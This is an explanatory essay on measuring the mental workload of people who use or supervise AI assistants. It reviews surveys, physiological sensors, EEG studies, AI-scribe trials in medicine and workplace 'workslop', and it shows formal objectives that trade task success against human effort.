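In Anthropic's test, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like *decision fatigue*, the idea that making many choices leaves people less able to make good ones. It could also be habit, since people who have seen 50 harmless requests may expect the next one to be harmless too. Giving some testers a break halfway through could help separate the two explanations, because a break should reduce fatigue but have little effect on habit.

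Decision fatigue should be treated with caution because much of the research behind it grew out of *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated an ego-depletion experiment in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues tested the theory in 36 laboratories and found at most a very small effect. The best-known evidence from real decisions is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings, in which judges granted fewer requests as a session wore on and more after a break. Critics replied that the order of cases wasn't random, since prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last. People may still get worse at reviewing requests over a full day of supervising agents, which is much longer than the laboratory tasks. But a falling catch rate alone doesn't establish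 that decisions have used up a mental resource.

In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers for the consulting firm BCG. They define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it, and those who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. The researchers also linked brain fry to more errors and a stronger intention to quit.

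The 14% comes from a yes-or-no question about whether people had ever felt this way, so it doesn't show how often or how badly they feel it. The question also names AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge whether the tools or the rest of the job had tired them. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% in management. Running several agents is probably more common in software than in marketing, so supervision is unlikely to explain all of the fatigue. Overworked people may also be both more tired and more inclined to run several agents at once, and a single survey can't separate that from fatigue caused by the agents.

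## Do body sensors and second tasks measure load better?

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. A second task or a body sensor collects data every few seconds during the work, so a researcher can separate the time a developer spent checking an agent's code from the time spent waiting for it. However, a slow response to the second task or a wide pupil is only an indirect sign of load, and researchers still have to interpret it.

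### Responding to a signal while working

The second-task method assumes that attention is limited, so a demanding main task leaves less of it for anything else. According to *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, this approach has the longest history of any way of measuring workload. Its best-known version is the Detection-Response Task, which has an international standard for research on drivers. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, describe the procedure:

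1. Every three to five seconds, the person receives a signal, such as a light, a tone or a buzz near the collarbone.
2. The person presses a button attached to a finger as soon as they notice it.
3. Software records the response time and counts a press as a hit if it comes between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal.
4. The person responds to the signals both with and without the task under study. Slower responses and more misses during the task indicate less spare attention.

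Suppose a developer does this for ten minutes in each of three conditions. With a signal every four seconds on average, each condition has 150 signals.

| | Signals only | Writing code by hand | Checking an agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time (milliseconds) | 300 | 400 | 520 |
| Missed signals | 2 | 6 | 24 |

Writing code slows the developer's responses by 100 milliseconds and checking slows them by 220. Checking leaves less spare attention, but it isn't necessarily 2.2 times as demanding, because nobody knows how much attention a millisecond represents. Missed signals also matter because the average covers only the signals the developer answered, so someone who misses every signal at the hardest moments can still have a fast average.

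People can miss a light because they are looking elsewhere, so a buzz or a tone is a more reliable signal for work that involves a lot of reading. A finger button gets in the way of typing, so a pedal, which some driving studies have used, may suit office work better.

The second task can also disturb the first. Stojmenova and Sodnik had people drive at a steady speed in a simulator, with and without the signals and with and without a memory task. When drivers had to answer signals, their acceleration varied more and they took longer on the memory task. Their pupils were not significantly larger, and Stojmenova and Sodnik conclude that the signals add no cognitive load. That conclusion seems too strong, because a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a small increase in load and the drivers' performance was worse. Researchers who also want to know how long work with an assistant takes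 should time it in separate sessions without signals.

### What the sensors record

Body sensors don't give the person anything extra to do, but many things besides mental work affect their readings.

| Signal | What the instrument records | Usual sign of higher load | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | The diameter of the pupil | Wider pupils | Brightness of the room and screen |
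| Fixations | Where the eyes rest, and for how long | Longer or more frequent fixations | Page layout, interest in the content |
| Heart activity | The time between beats | A faster, more regular beat | Exercise, stress, noise, temperature |
| Skin conductance | How well the skin conducts electricity, which depends on sweat | Higher conductance | Stress, heat, humidity, hydration |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Small voltages on the scalp | Stronger theta waves (4–7 per second) at the front, weaker alpha waves (7–12 per second) further back | Movements of the face, eyes and body, electrical noise |

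Using an assistant can trigger some of these other influences. When a developer looks from a dark code editor to a white chat window, their pupils will narrow regardless of how hard the question is. Talking moves the face and changes breathing, so dictating a request can disturb both EEG and heart readings.

Researchers usually estimate load from a signal by recording the person at rest, removing noise such as blinks from the EEG, and comparing the working period with the resting one. One EEG index divides theta power at the front of the head by alpha power further back. If a developer's theta power is 4 and alpha power is 8 at rest, the index is 0.5. If theta rises to 6 and alpha falls to 5 while the developer checks code, the index is 1.2, or 2.4 times the resting value. As with response times, the increase suggests more load, but it doesn't show that load is 2.4 times as high.

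Researchers don't always agree on which direction of change in a brain signal means more load. Pereira, Sigcha and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies of people working with industrial robots in *Capturing Mental Workload Through Physiological Sensors in Human–Robot Collaboration*. In one study, theta rose relative to alpha as workload increased. Others treated a rise in alpha relative to theta as a sign of focus. The two ratios are inverses, so neither can be a general sign that someone is working harder, although differences in tasks and electrode positions may explain some of the conflict.

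Blink rate is just as ambiguous. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, a 2026 review of 87 software studies, treats less frequent blinking as a sign of higher load. But in one of the robot studies, people blinked more when they did sums aloud during an assembly task. Speaking may have contributed to the increase.

### How often researchers use each measure

Of the 25 robot studies, 13 measured brain activity, 10 heart activity, 7 skin conductance and 4 the eyes. Nineteen also collected participants' own ratings. Most studies had between 10 and 20 participants, and one had two. Three studies found no difference in heart rate between conditions, while two found that it changed with load.

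Software researchers rely more on simpler measures. In the usability review, performance measures such as completion time account for 19% of uses, the NASA-TLX for 12% and fixations for 11%. Skin conductance accounts for 7%, EEG and second tasks for 6% each, and pupil size, blink rate and heart measures for 4% each. The review presents these as percentages of studies, but they add up to 100 across all methods, so they are probably percentages of all uses.

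The usability review rates nearly all of these methods as effective, mainly because their results tended to agree with each other and with task difficulty. This is useful evidence, but few of the studies were designed to validate a measure. Two sensors can also agree because both respond to something other than mental load. Stress, for example, raises heart rate and skin conductance, so a frustrating interface could affect both even if it required little thought.

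Combining sensors may help when their errors differ. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* describes a study of construction work with machines in which a model classified workload with 72% accuracy from EEG alone, 60% from pulse and skin signals, and 86% from all three.

### Predicting NASA-TLX scores

In *Interpretable Multimodal Framework for Assessing Cognitive Load and Stress*, Baressi Šegota, Etinger and colleagues (2026) used EEG, heart and skin signals, and facial expressions to train a model that predicts the NASA-TLX scores people gave after tasks with a robot. They report a much more impressive result, an R² of 0.98, which means that the predictions account for 98% of the variation in the scores.

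The researchers left out one participant at a time, trained the model on the rest, and tested it on the person left out. This is the right basic design, because a model trained on someone's data can learn that person's habits. But they also used these tests to choose the model's settings, keeping those that scored best. Every participant's data therefore influenced the settings, so the 0.98 is probably too high. They also don't report how many people took part.

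The separation of tasks was weaker, because the model received the name of the task as an input and the researchers never tested it on a task it had not seen. It could therefore have learned which tasks people generally rate as harder, without learning much from their body signals. The researchers' analysis of the model's predictions ranked EEG features as the most influential, which counts against this explanation. Comparing the model with one given only the task names would have been a better check.

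Another reason to doubt the result is that the model predicts strangers' ratings much better than people reproduced their own in Hart and Staveland's study, where repeated ratings had a correlation of 0.83 (an R² of about 0.69). The comparison is rough, but such a model should pass a very strict test before anyone relies on it.

Other models have done worse on new people and tasks. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 studies that used machine learning to estimate workload. Models averaged 85.6% accuracy on the people they were trained on and 80.3% on new people. These averages come from different studies, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much accuracy falls with new people. A clearer example is a model that was right 95% of the time within one level of difficulty, 72% across levels and 54% across tasks. The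 last figure is the most relevant to AI assistants, because their users constantly bring them new tasks.

Even if sensor data predicted the questionnaire ratings perfectly, this would show only that sensors can replace the questionnaire, not that either one measures workload. The model would also reproduce any bias in the ratings, such as the effect of a friendly chatbot on frustration. Replacing the questionnaire could still be useful, because the assistant would not have to interrupt people for ratings. But the questionnaire usually gives one score per task, so researchers can't use it to check minute-by-minute estimates, which are a main reason for using sensors.

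About 28% of the studies that Das and colleagues reviewed trained their models on people's ratings. Roughly 55% used more objective labels, such as the difficulty of the task. That avoids biased ratings, but a task gets the same difficulty label whether a beginner or an expert does it, even though the beginner may find it more demanding. Only seven of the 75 studies tested a system that adapted to people's estimated workload while they used it.

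### Brain recordings of people using language models

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded EEG from 54 people who wrote essays in three sessions. Eighteen used a language model, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tool. They reported that connectivity, or how closely the signals at different electrodes were related, was weakest in the language-model users, who were also worst at quoting from their own essays. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which people from the language-model and no-tool groups swapped conditions. The former language-model users still showed some of the earlier differences. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* covered the result and included other scientists' warnings against overinterpreting it.

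Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on Kosmyna*, raise several objections:

- The researchers counted a connection when it was significantly stronger in one group than in another. A low count therefore doesn't establish that a group's brain activity was weak overall.
- They ran up to 1,000 analyses and did not explain clearly how they corrected for this. Without any correction, 1,000 tests of differences that don't exist would produce about 50 false alarms at the usual 5% threshold.
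- The sample was small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study needed about 159 people, though they assume a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is stricter than the usual 80%.
- The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group without tools, which doesn't fit the claim that handing over more work steadily increases the cognitive cost.

The objection about counting connections matters most for measuring effort, because a larger sample would not remove it. People plausibly put less mental work into an essay when a model writes much of it, and they may struggle to quote sentences they did not write. But neither result shows that the model damaged their ability to think.

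A smaller experiment found that EEG and ratings agreed. *The cognitive impacts of large language model interactions on problem solving* describes 12 people who did complex reasoning tasks alone and with GPT-4. With GPT-4, they had weaker theta waves at the front of the head and rated the work as less demanding (49.2 on the NASA-TLX, against 61.8 alone). A brain response linked to attention became stronger, so the weaker theta waves don't mean that their brains were less active overall. The sample is very small, and the results don't show whether GPT-4 made the reasoning easier or people left more of it to GPT-4.

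The evidence from programming is less consistent. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) recorded EEG, eye, skin and heart signals while participants programmed with and without AI. With AI, theta fell relative to alpha in the first task, and blinking increased in the second. The researchers interpret both as signs of lower engagement, but the evidence would be stronger if the same signal had changed in both tasks.

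The order of the conditions can also distort such comparisons. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) recorded participants' EEG while they worked on the same brief on two days, first with an ordinary chatbot and then with a system that helps people write prompts. An assistant marked on the recording when each person was writing, waiting or reading, which lets researchers compare these stages. But lower load on the second day could come from familiarity with the brief.

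### When measures disagree

Two measures can disagree even when both work properly. For example, someone who skims a long plan may rate its mental demand as high but answer a buzzer quickly, because the rating reflects demand and the response time reflects exertion. A tense user may have high skin conductance but plenty of spare attention.

A measure is flawed if it doesn't respond to a clear change in what it is supposed to measure. Researchers can check this by having participants do an easy and a hard memory task before they use the assistant. If their pupils widen on the hard task but not while they check the assistant's work, the checking was probably less demanding than the hard task, provided the lighting stayed the same. If their pupils don't widen on the hard task either, researchers can't use the pupil readings to judge how demanding the checking was.

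Without such a check, researchers can explain away almost any conflict by claiming that the measures record different aspects of load. They should choose a measure that fits the question and state in advance what result they expect. A second task suits a study of whether a supervisor has enough attention left to notice a problem, and a rating suits a study of how the work felt. Sensors are most useful for finding the moments in a session when load may have risen. But a researcher who decides only afterwards whether more blinking means strain or relaxation can make the data support either conclusion.

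## Do AI assistants lower the total burden or move it?

An AI assistant can save its user effort but leave someone else with more work. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, because hospital software logs how long doctors spend on patients' records and many studies also ask doctors to rate their workload. Most of these studies concern *AI scribes*, which record doctor-patient conversations and draft notes for the doctor to edit and sign. Doctors who use scribes report lower workload, but their logged time falls only slightly, and few studies measure the effect on anyone else.

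### Rated load and logged time

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. Thirteen of the studies were about AI scribes. The table gives pooled changes, expressed in standard deviations so that different scales can be compared.

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Change with a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
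|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX effort | 2 | −1.29 | −2.16 to −0.42 |
| NASA-TLX temporal demand | 2 | −1.46 | −2.81 to −0.11 |
| NASA-TLX mental demand | 2 | −1.29 | −3.64 to +1.07 |
| Documentation time | 2 | −0.24 | −1.10 to +0.61 |

In these units, rated effort fell about five times as much as documentation time, and the fall in time was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because only one study contributed to both figures.

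The ratings also come from weak studies. The two that produced the NASA-TLX figures compared clinicians before and after they got a scribe, with no comparison group, and one took place in a health system that had invested in the scribe's maker. Gong and colleagues judged ten of the 21 studies to be at serious or critical risk of bias. Three studies suggest that scribes roughly halve the odds of burnout (odds ratio 0.47), but the reviewers' predicted range for a new clinic is 0.06 to 3.82, which means burnout there could almost disappear or become much more common.

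The review reports a workload reduction of 14 to 40 points on a 100-point scale. The upper figure appears to be a mistake, because it seems to come from a randomised trial that found a 39.9-point reduction on a scale that ran to 400.

### Two randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) is the strongest test of scribes so far. It randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use its competitor Nabla, or work as usual for two months. The changes below are relative to the group that worked as usual, with 95% confidence intervals.

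| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which doctors used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load (0–400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0–4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

DAX users saved no detectable time, but their task load fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 points for Nabla users. Gong and colleagues treat 10 points as the smallest difference that matters, so the benefit is around that threshold. Doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their ratings but is less likely to have influenced the time logs. But they used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect on a visit with a scribe could be larger than these averages.

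The other trial had fewer participants but heavier use. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in three waves, and the typical rate of use was 71%. Time in notes fell by about 20 minutes a day (0.34 hours). After-hours work fell by about 11 minutes (0.19 hours), but this was not significant once the researchers excluded extreme values produced by their data processing.

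### Where the saved minutes go

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) used logs from ordinary practice at five US academic institutions to compare 1,809 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system as a whole. Their time in the system outside working hours did not fall significantly.

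Some of the saved time may have gone to other record work, such as checking earlier notes or answering patients' messages. The evidence for this is weak because the two estimates' confidence intervals overlap and the researchers did not track how clinicians used the time.

A comparison group makes a large difference to estimates of time saved. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while non-users' time fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. Without the non-users, the scribe would appear to have saved 0.5 minutes per visit, but users' time fell by only 0.2 minutes more than non-users' time.

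Doctors' own impressions are a poor guide to the time they save, as METR found with software developers. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), 86.5% of surveyed physicians thought their scribe had reduced documentation time, but this belief had no significant association with the change in their logged time. A physician whose logged time had not changed had a predicted 31% chance of reporting a significant reduction. The researchers suggest that scribes relieve doctors of remembering the conversation, which could feel like saved time. If so, the work has become easier for these doctors even though they are mistaken about the time saved.

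### From writing to checking

AI scribes replace some of clinicians' writing with reading drafts. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a simulation in which documentation took up 36.3% of a visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But the whole visit, including the time to review and edit the draft, was not significantly shorter. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, which covers 14 emergency departments, found a lower documentation burden but also a new responsibility to review, edit and legally sign the drafts.

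None of the 21 studies in the review used a validated instrument to measure the effort of checking AI output. Gong and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet tell whether AI reduces clinicians' mental burden or shifts it from writing to checking. That seems slightly too pessimistic for AI scribes. Doctors rating their documentation workload presumably include the checking, so lower ratings suggest that checking a note is easier than writing one.

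The ratings can't include checking that doctors should have done but skipped. Doctors in the trial of DAX and Nabla reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with averages of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. An error that a doctor misses may become work for a nurse, a pharmacist or the next doctor, or it may harm the patient.

Tools that interpret scans or issue alerts did less well in the review. With a tool that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans, radiologists' workload ratings stayed about the same, but reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. In a children's emergency department, workload on the NASA-TLX rose from 43 to 57 after the hospital introduced an AI model that warns of sepsis. A decision aid for massive blood transfusions did better, with a workload score of 57.1, compared with 64.5 for paper guidance.

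These are single studies, and the reviewers rate the evidence for both kinds of tool as very uncertain. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a scribe takes over a job the doctor would otherwise do, whereas an alert adds something to check. The radiologist still has to read the whole scan and must also consider the tool's marks. The transfusion aid is like a scribe because it replaced a paper guide that staff would otherwise have had to consult.

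Extra checking doesn't always make work feel harder. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that predicts patients' risks and shows the evidence behind each prediction. The 16 clinicians reported lower workload with the system than without it, but the total time they took did not differ significantly. Senior clinicians examined the underlying data more actively than junior ones and took slightly longer with the system than without it. The difference by seniority is only suggestive because the sample was so small.

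### From the user to a colleague

Some organisations deliberately give the checking to another person. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a Massachusetts health system in which AI drafted the notes and a remote human scribe reviewed and finalised them. The study's main outcomes were clinicians' after-hours work, late notes and financial productivity. None of these includes the scribe's hours, so if clinicians worked less, some of their work may have moved to the scribe.

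When AI shifts work from one person to another in offices, the shift is usually unplanned. Researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp coined the term "workslop" for AI-made work that looks good but "lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Managers told the researchers about redoing an employee's project or sending it back.

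BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports a September 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, in which 40% had received workslop in the past month and 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time. The Decoder reports that 40% of it came from peers, while similar shares went up to managers (18%) and down to staff (16%).

Respondents estimated that each case took them an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes. BetterUp estimates this is about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work personally. On those figures, the organisation loses about 20 minutes per case, plus any time the sender spent on the AI version.

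None of these times were measured. Respondents recalled how long a frustrating episode took, and the comparison also depends on a guess about how long somebody else's work would have taken. Respondents may also have blamed AI for poor work that a colleague wrote without it, and the survey has no figure for how much time bad work wasted before AI.

BetterUp's best-known figure is an annual loss of $9 million for a company of 10,000 people. This assumes that 40% of employees are affected and that the loss is an estimated $186 a month for each of them. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is no more reliable than the recollections behind it, and BetterUp has an interest in the problem because it sells coaching. The survey is good evidence that many workers resent AI-made work from colleagues, but it doesn't reliably measure how many hours they lose.

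### From one task to more tasks

People can also spend the time an assistant saves on more work. Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, report on an eight-month study of a US technology company with 200 employees. Ye regularly observed employees at work and conducted more than 40 interviews. In an interview with Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school, she described employees who took on work that someone else would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They also sent prompts during lunch or in the evening and worked on several things at once. According to a passage of the article quoted in Willison (2026), they also revived tasks they had long put off, because AI could "handle them" in the background.

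Employees often did this without being asked. They described feeling excited while using the tools, but some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. A rating collected just after a task might therefore miss the strain that builds up over weeks.

Observation and interviews are good for learning how work expands, but they don't measure the added hours. The study also covers one company and has no comparison group, so a busy year or a new product could explain some of the change.

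In a study by Rotenstein and colleagues, clinicians who adopted AI scribes delivered about 0.49 more visits a week than they otherwise would have, an increase of 1.7%. None of the institutions required them to book extra patients in return for a scribe, and their after-hours work did not grow. Extra tasks do appear when documentation gets faster, but the effect at these hospitals was small, and the added visits were useful at least to the patients who got them.

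### A ledger of total burden

People often disagree about whether an assistant saves effort because they count different things. Suppose an analyst writes a market report with an assistant. One colleague has to turn the report into a recommendation the same day, and another finds a wrong figure in it two weeks later.

| Person and task | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
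| Analyst writes the report, or prompts and checks | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| First colleague reads it and works out what it means | 15 | 35 | +20 |
| Second colleague corrects the figure two weeks later | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Total | 75 | 85 | +10 |

The analyst saves 20 minutes and can truthfully report that the assistant helps, but the colleagues lose 30 minutes in total, so the team loses 10 minutes overall. A researcher who counts everyone's time but stops at the end of the first day would find no net change in time.

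The result also depends on what would have happened without the assistant. If the analyst could have adapted last quarter's report in 35 minutes and the first colleague had read it in the usual 15, the total would have been 50 minutes, so using the assistant adds 35 minutes. If nobody would have written the report without AI, all 85 minutes are extra work, which is justified only if the report was worth that time.

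In hospitals too, the measured effect of AI depends on what it is compared with. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, reports a study of more than 198,000 emergency visits. Compared with having no scribe, AI scribes reduced doctors' documentation time by 1.6 minutes per note, and human scribes reduced it by 3.3 minutes. A hospital that replaces human scribes with AI may therefore add about 1.7 minutes per note to its doctors' work, though it no longer has to pay the scribes. At the University of Wisconsin, where Afshar and Baumann ran their trial, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35 as AI spread, and the cost fell by $4.4 million. Measuring only doctors' time would leave out that saving, just as it left out the virtual scribe's work in the other Massachusetts programme.

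Time is also an incomplete measure of burden, because some minutes are more tiring than others. A separate tally of workload ratings would help, but adding ratings across people is even harder to justify than adding the six scales for one person.

The number of readers can matter more than the time the author saves. If three colleagues had to interpret the analyst's report and each lost 20 minutes, the team would be 50 minutes worse off. If the assistant had instead made the report clear enough to save each of them five minutes, the team would gain 25 minutes, even counting the time spent correcting the wrong figure.

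Clinical notes have many readers too, and the evidence is mixed on whether AI scribes save those readers time. AI scribes in the Mass General Brigham study produced longer notes, which may take the next doctor longer to read. In the 14 emergency departments, notes contained less text copied from earlier ones and were ready 3.4 hours sooner for patients admitted to hospital, so a doctor on the ward may have spent less time looking for information. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to time the people who read the notes as well as those who sign them.

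## How is human effort written into an assistant's objective?

An *assistance objective* is the quantity that developers design or train an assistant to maximise. If it covers only the quality of the result, it doesn't reward the assistant for sparing anyone effort, and asking a twentieth question is worthwhile if it improves the result even slightly. Developers can prevent this by adding an *effort term*, which penalises the assistant for the human effort it causes. They also have to decide whose effort counts. Most formal models count only the user's, so an assistant that saved an analyst 20 minutes but created 30 minutes of work for two colleagues would look like a success.

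### The main forms

In the simplest form, the assistant maximises task success minus weighted effort:

*R* − *w* · *U*

*R* is the success of the task, *U* is the human effort spent on it, and *w* is the *effort weight*, the amount of success worth giving up to save one unit of effort. Zhang and colleagues use this form with their attention cost as *U*, and as an illustration they set *w* at three points on a 100-point task score. A weight is meaningless without its units. If a developer switched to a task score between 0 and 1 and left the weight at 3, the penalty for one question would exceed the highest possible task score.

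A developer can instead set a limit *B* and maximise *R* on the condition that *U* never exceeds *B*. Interruption budgets work this way. A limit on *average* effort is much weaker because, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out, it doesn't bound the effort in each session. An assistant that averages two questions per task might ask none in nine tasks and 20 in the tenth. A hard limit needs a rule that stops the assistant from asking questions, even if it has more to ask.

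A limit can also cover many cases at once. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors or an algorithm can detect in photographs. The aim is to minimise the total error:

Σ *g*(*x*) over automated cases + Σ *f*(*x*, *k*) over the other cases, with Σ *k* ≤ *B*

Here *g*(*x*) is the algorithm's error on case *x*, *f*(*x*, *k*) is the error when doctors spend *k* units of effort on it, and *B* is the total effort available. Suppose a clinic has 100 photographs and enough time for 100 readings. If the algorithm handles 60 photographs alone, the other 40 can have two or three readings each. In the study, the error rate was about 5.5% when doctors did all the work, 4% when the algorithm did, and 3.5% when they divided it. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so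 doctors' effort was better spent on the rest.

A limit on effort also implies a value for *w*. If the clinic has divided its readings among the photographs as well as possible, the last reading of each photograph prevents about the same amount of error. That amount serves as *w*, although nobody had to choose it directly.

A developer who can't choose a weight or a limit can report a set of best trade-offs, called the *Pareto frontier*. It contains every version of the assistant that no other version beats on one measure without losing on the other. The averages from Zhang and colleagues' customer-service tests give a simple frontier, and each point on it suits users with a different effort weight:

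| Points a user would give up to save one unit of attention | Best policy |
|---|---|
| More than about 5.8 | Ask no optional questions |
| About 3.4 to 5.8 | Ask at most one |
| About 1.8 to 3.4 | Ask at most two |
| Less than about 1.8 | Ask without a limit |

A limit of three questions isn't clearly best at any weight. At about 1.8 points per unit, it roughly ties with a limit of two and with no limit. A developer could still impose a limit of three directly, but an assistant that maximises *R* − *w* · *U* would have little reason to choose it.

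### Effort saved compared with working alone

An assistant can do well on all of these measures even if the person would have finished sooner without it. To rule this out, Freedman and Williams (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, define helpfulness as a saving:

helpfulness = cost when the person works alone − cost when the person and robot work together

A person making a blueberry pie alone needs nine steps. It takes six with a robot that preheats the oven while the person fetches the butter, so the robot's helpfulness is three steps, or a third of the original effort. Helpfulness can be negative if the robot keeps dropping the flour. But if helpfulness counts only the person's actions, the robot scores highest by doing everything itself. Freedman and Williams suggest penalizing inaction too, so that the person's waiting counts.

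Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, make a saving a condition of helping at all. Their robot chooses the plan that minimises

α · *k* + (1 − α) · Δ*C*

where *k* is the number of steps the robot takes before the person starts, Δ*C* is the person's cost with help minus their cost alone, and α sets the importance of waiting. Δ*C* must be negative, and *k* must stay below a maximum.

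Suppose a rescue worker needs 20 steps to find a medical kit. In one plan, the robot spends eight steps bringing the kit close, and the worker then needs six (Δ*C* = −14). In another, the robot spends three steps and the worker needs ten (Δ*C* = −10). The robot chooses the plan with the lower score. With α = 0.5, the plans score −3 and −3.5, so it chooses the second. With α = 0.2, they score −9.6 and −7.4, so it chooses the first. The worker must also know where the kit is, or she will search every room. In Kulkarni and colleagues' example, the robot therefore shows her the kit before leaving it in a room.

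The drawback of measuring savings is that somebody has to estimate how much effort the person would spend working alone. The METR trials showed that even experienced developers can misjudge this badly.

*PACT* (2026), a study of robots that ask for clarification, avoids both the baseline and an explicit weight by using a ratio:

score = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

This form still weights questions implicitly. A question raises the score only if the number of correct steps it adds is greater than the current score. A robot that is right 80% of the time without asking must therefore gain more than 0.8 correct steps per question on average, while one that is right 40% of the time needs to gain only more than 0.4. The formula penalizes better robots more for the same interruption, although the person answering may find it equally tiring.

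### When to ask and when to guess

The weighted form gives a simple rule for when an assistant should ask. The buyer in the earlier example needs a smart lock within a week, and the assistant isn't sure which of two models fits the door. Its guess is right with probability *p*. Success is worth *V*, and returning and replacing a wrong lock takes the buyer effort *K*. Answering a question takes the buyer effort *c* and tells the assistant which model fits.

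- If the assistant guesses, the expected value is *p* · *V* − (1 − *p*) · *K*.
- If the assistant asks, the value is *V* − *c*.

Asking is better when *V* − *c* is greater than *p* · *V* − (1 − *p*) · *K*, which simplifies to

*c* < (1 − *p*)(*V* + *K*)

The right-hand side is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause, which is the lost success plus the repair. With *p* = 0.8, *V* = 1, *K* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, the limit is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Since *c* is below this limit, the assistant should ask. As a check, guessing is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and asking is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

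Small changes to the situation can reverse the decision:

| Situation | Highest acceptable cost of a question | Best choice when *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | Ask |
| The assistant is 95% sure | 0.1 | Guess |
| Repair takes three times the effort | 0.8 | Ask |
| The assistant is still wrong 10% of the time after asking | 0.2 | Guess |
| The buyer can wait, so a replacement lock is as good as the first | 0.2 | Guess |

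In the last case, the buyer eventually gets the full value of the lock, so the only loss from an error is *K*. If the developer left *K* out of the objective, the limit would also fall to 0.2, and the assistant would guess when it should ask.

The rule also determines how confident an assistant must be before it acts without asking. In the original example, the assistant should ask whenever *p* is below 1 − 0.3/2, or 85%. If both the success and the repair were worth ten times as much, the threshold would rise to 98.5%. An assistant with a single fixed threshold will therefore ask too often about trivial matters or too rarely about important ones.

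### Acting, asking or waiting

The lock buyer had requested help, but an assistant that offers help unprompted also has the option of doing nothing. Horvitz described a rule for this wider choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) and applied it in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program. LookOut used the text of a message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked whether the user wanted it, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value.

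The rule needs a value for each combination of what the assistant does and what the user wants. The numbers here are invented:

| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the user wants the calendar with probability *p*, opening it is worth 0.2 + 0.8*p*, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.2*p*, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*p*. LookOut should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 37.5%, ask when it is between 37.5% and about 83%, and open the calendar above that.

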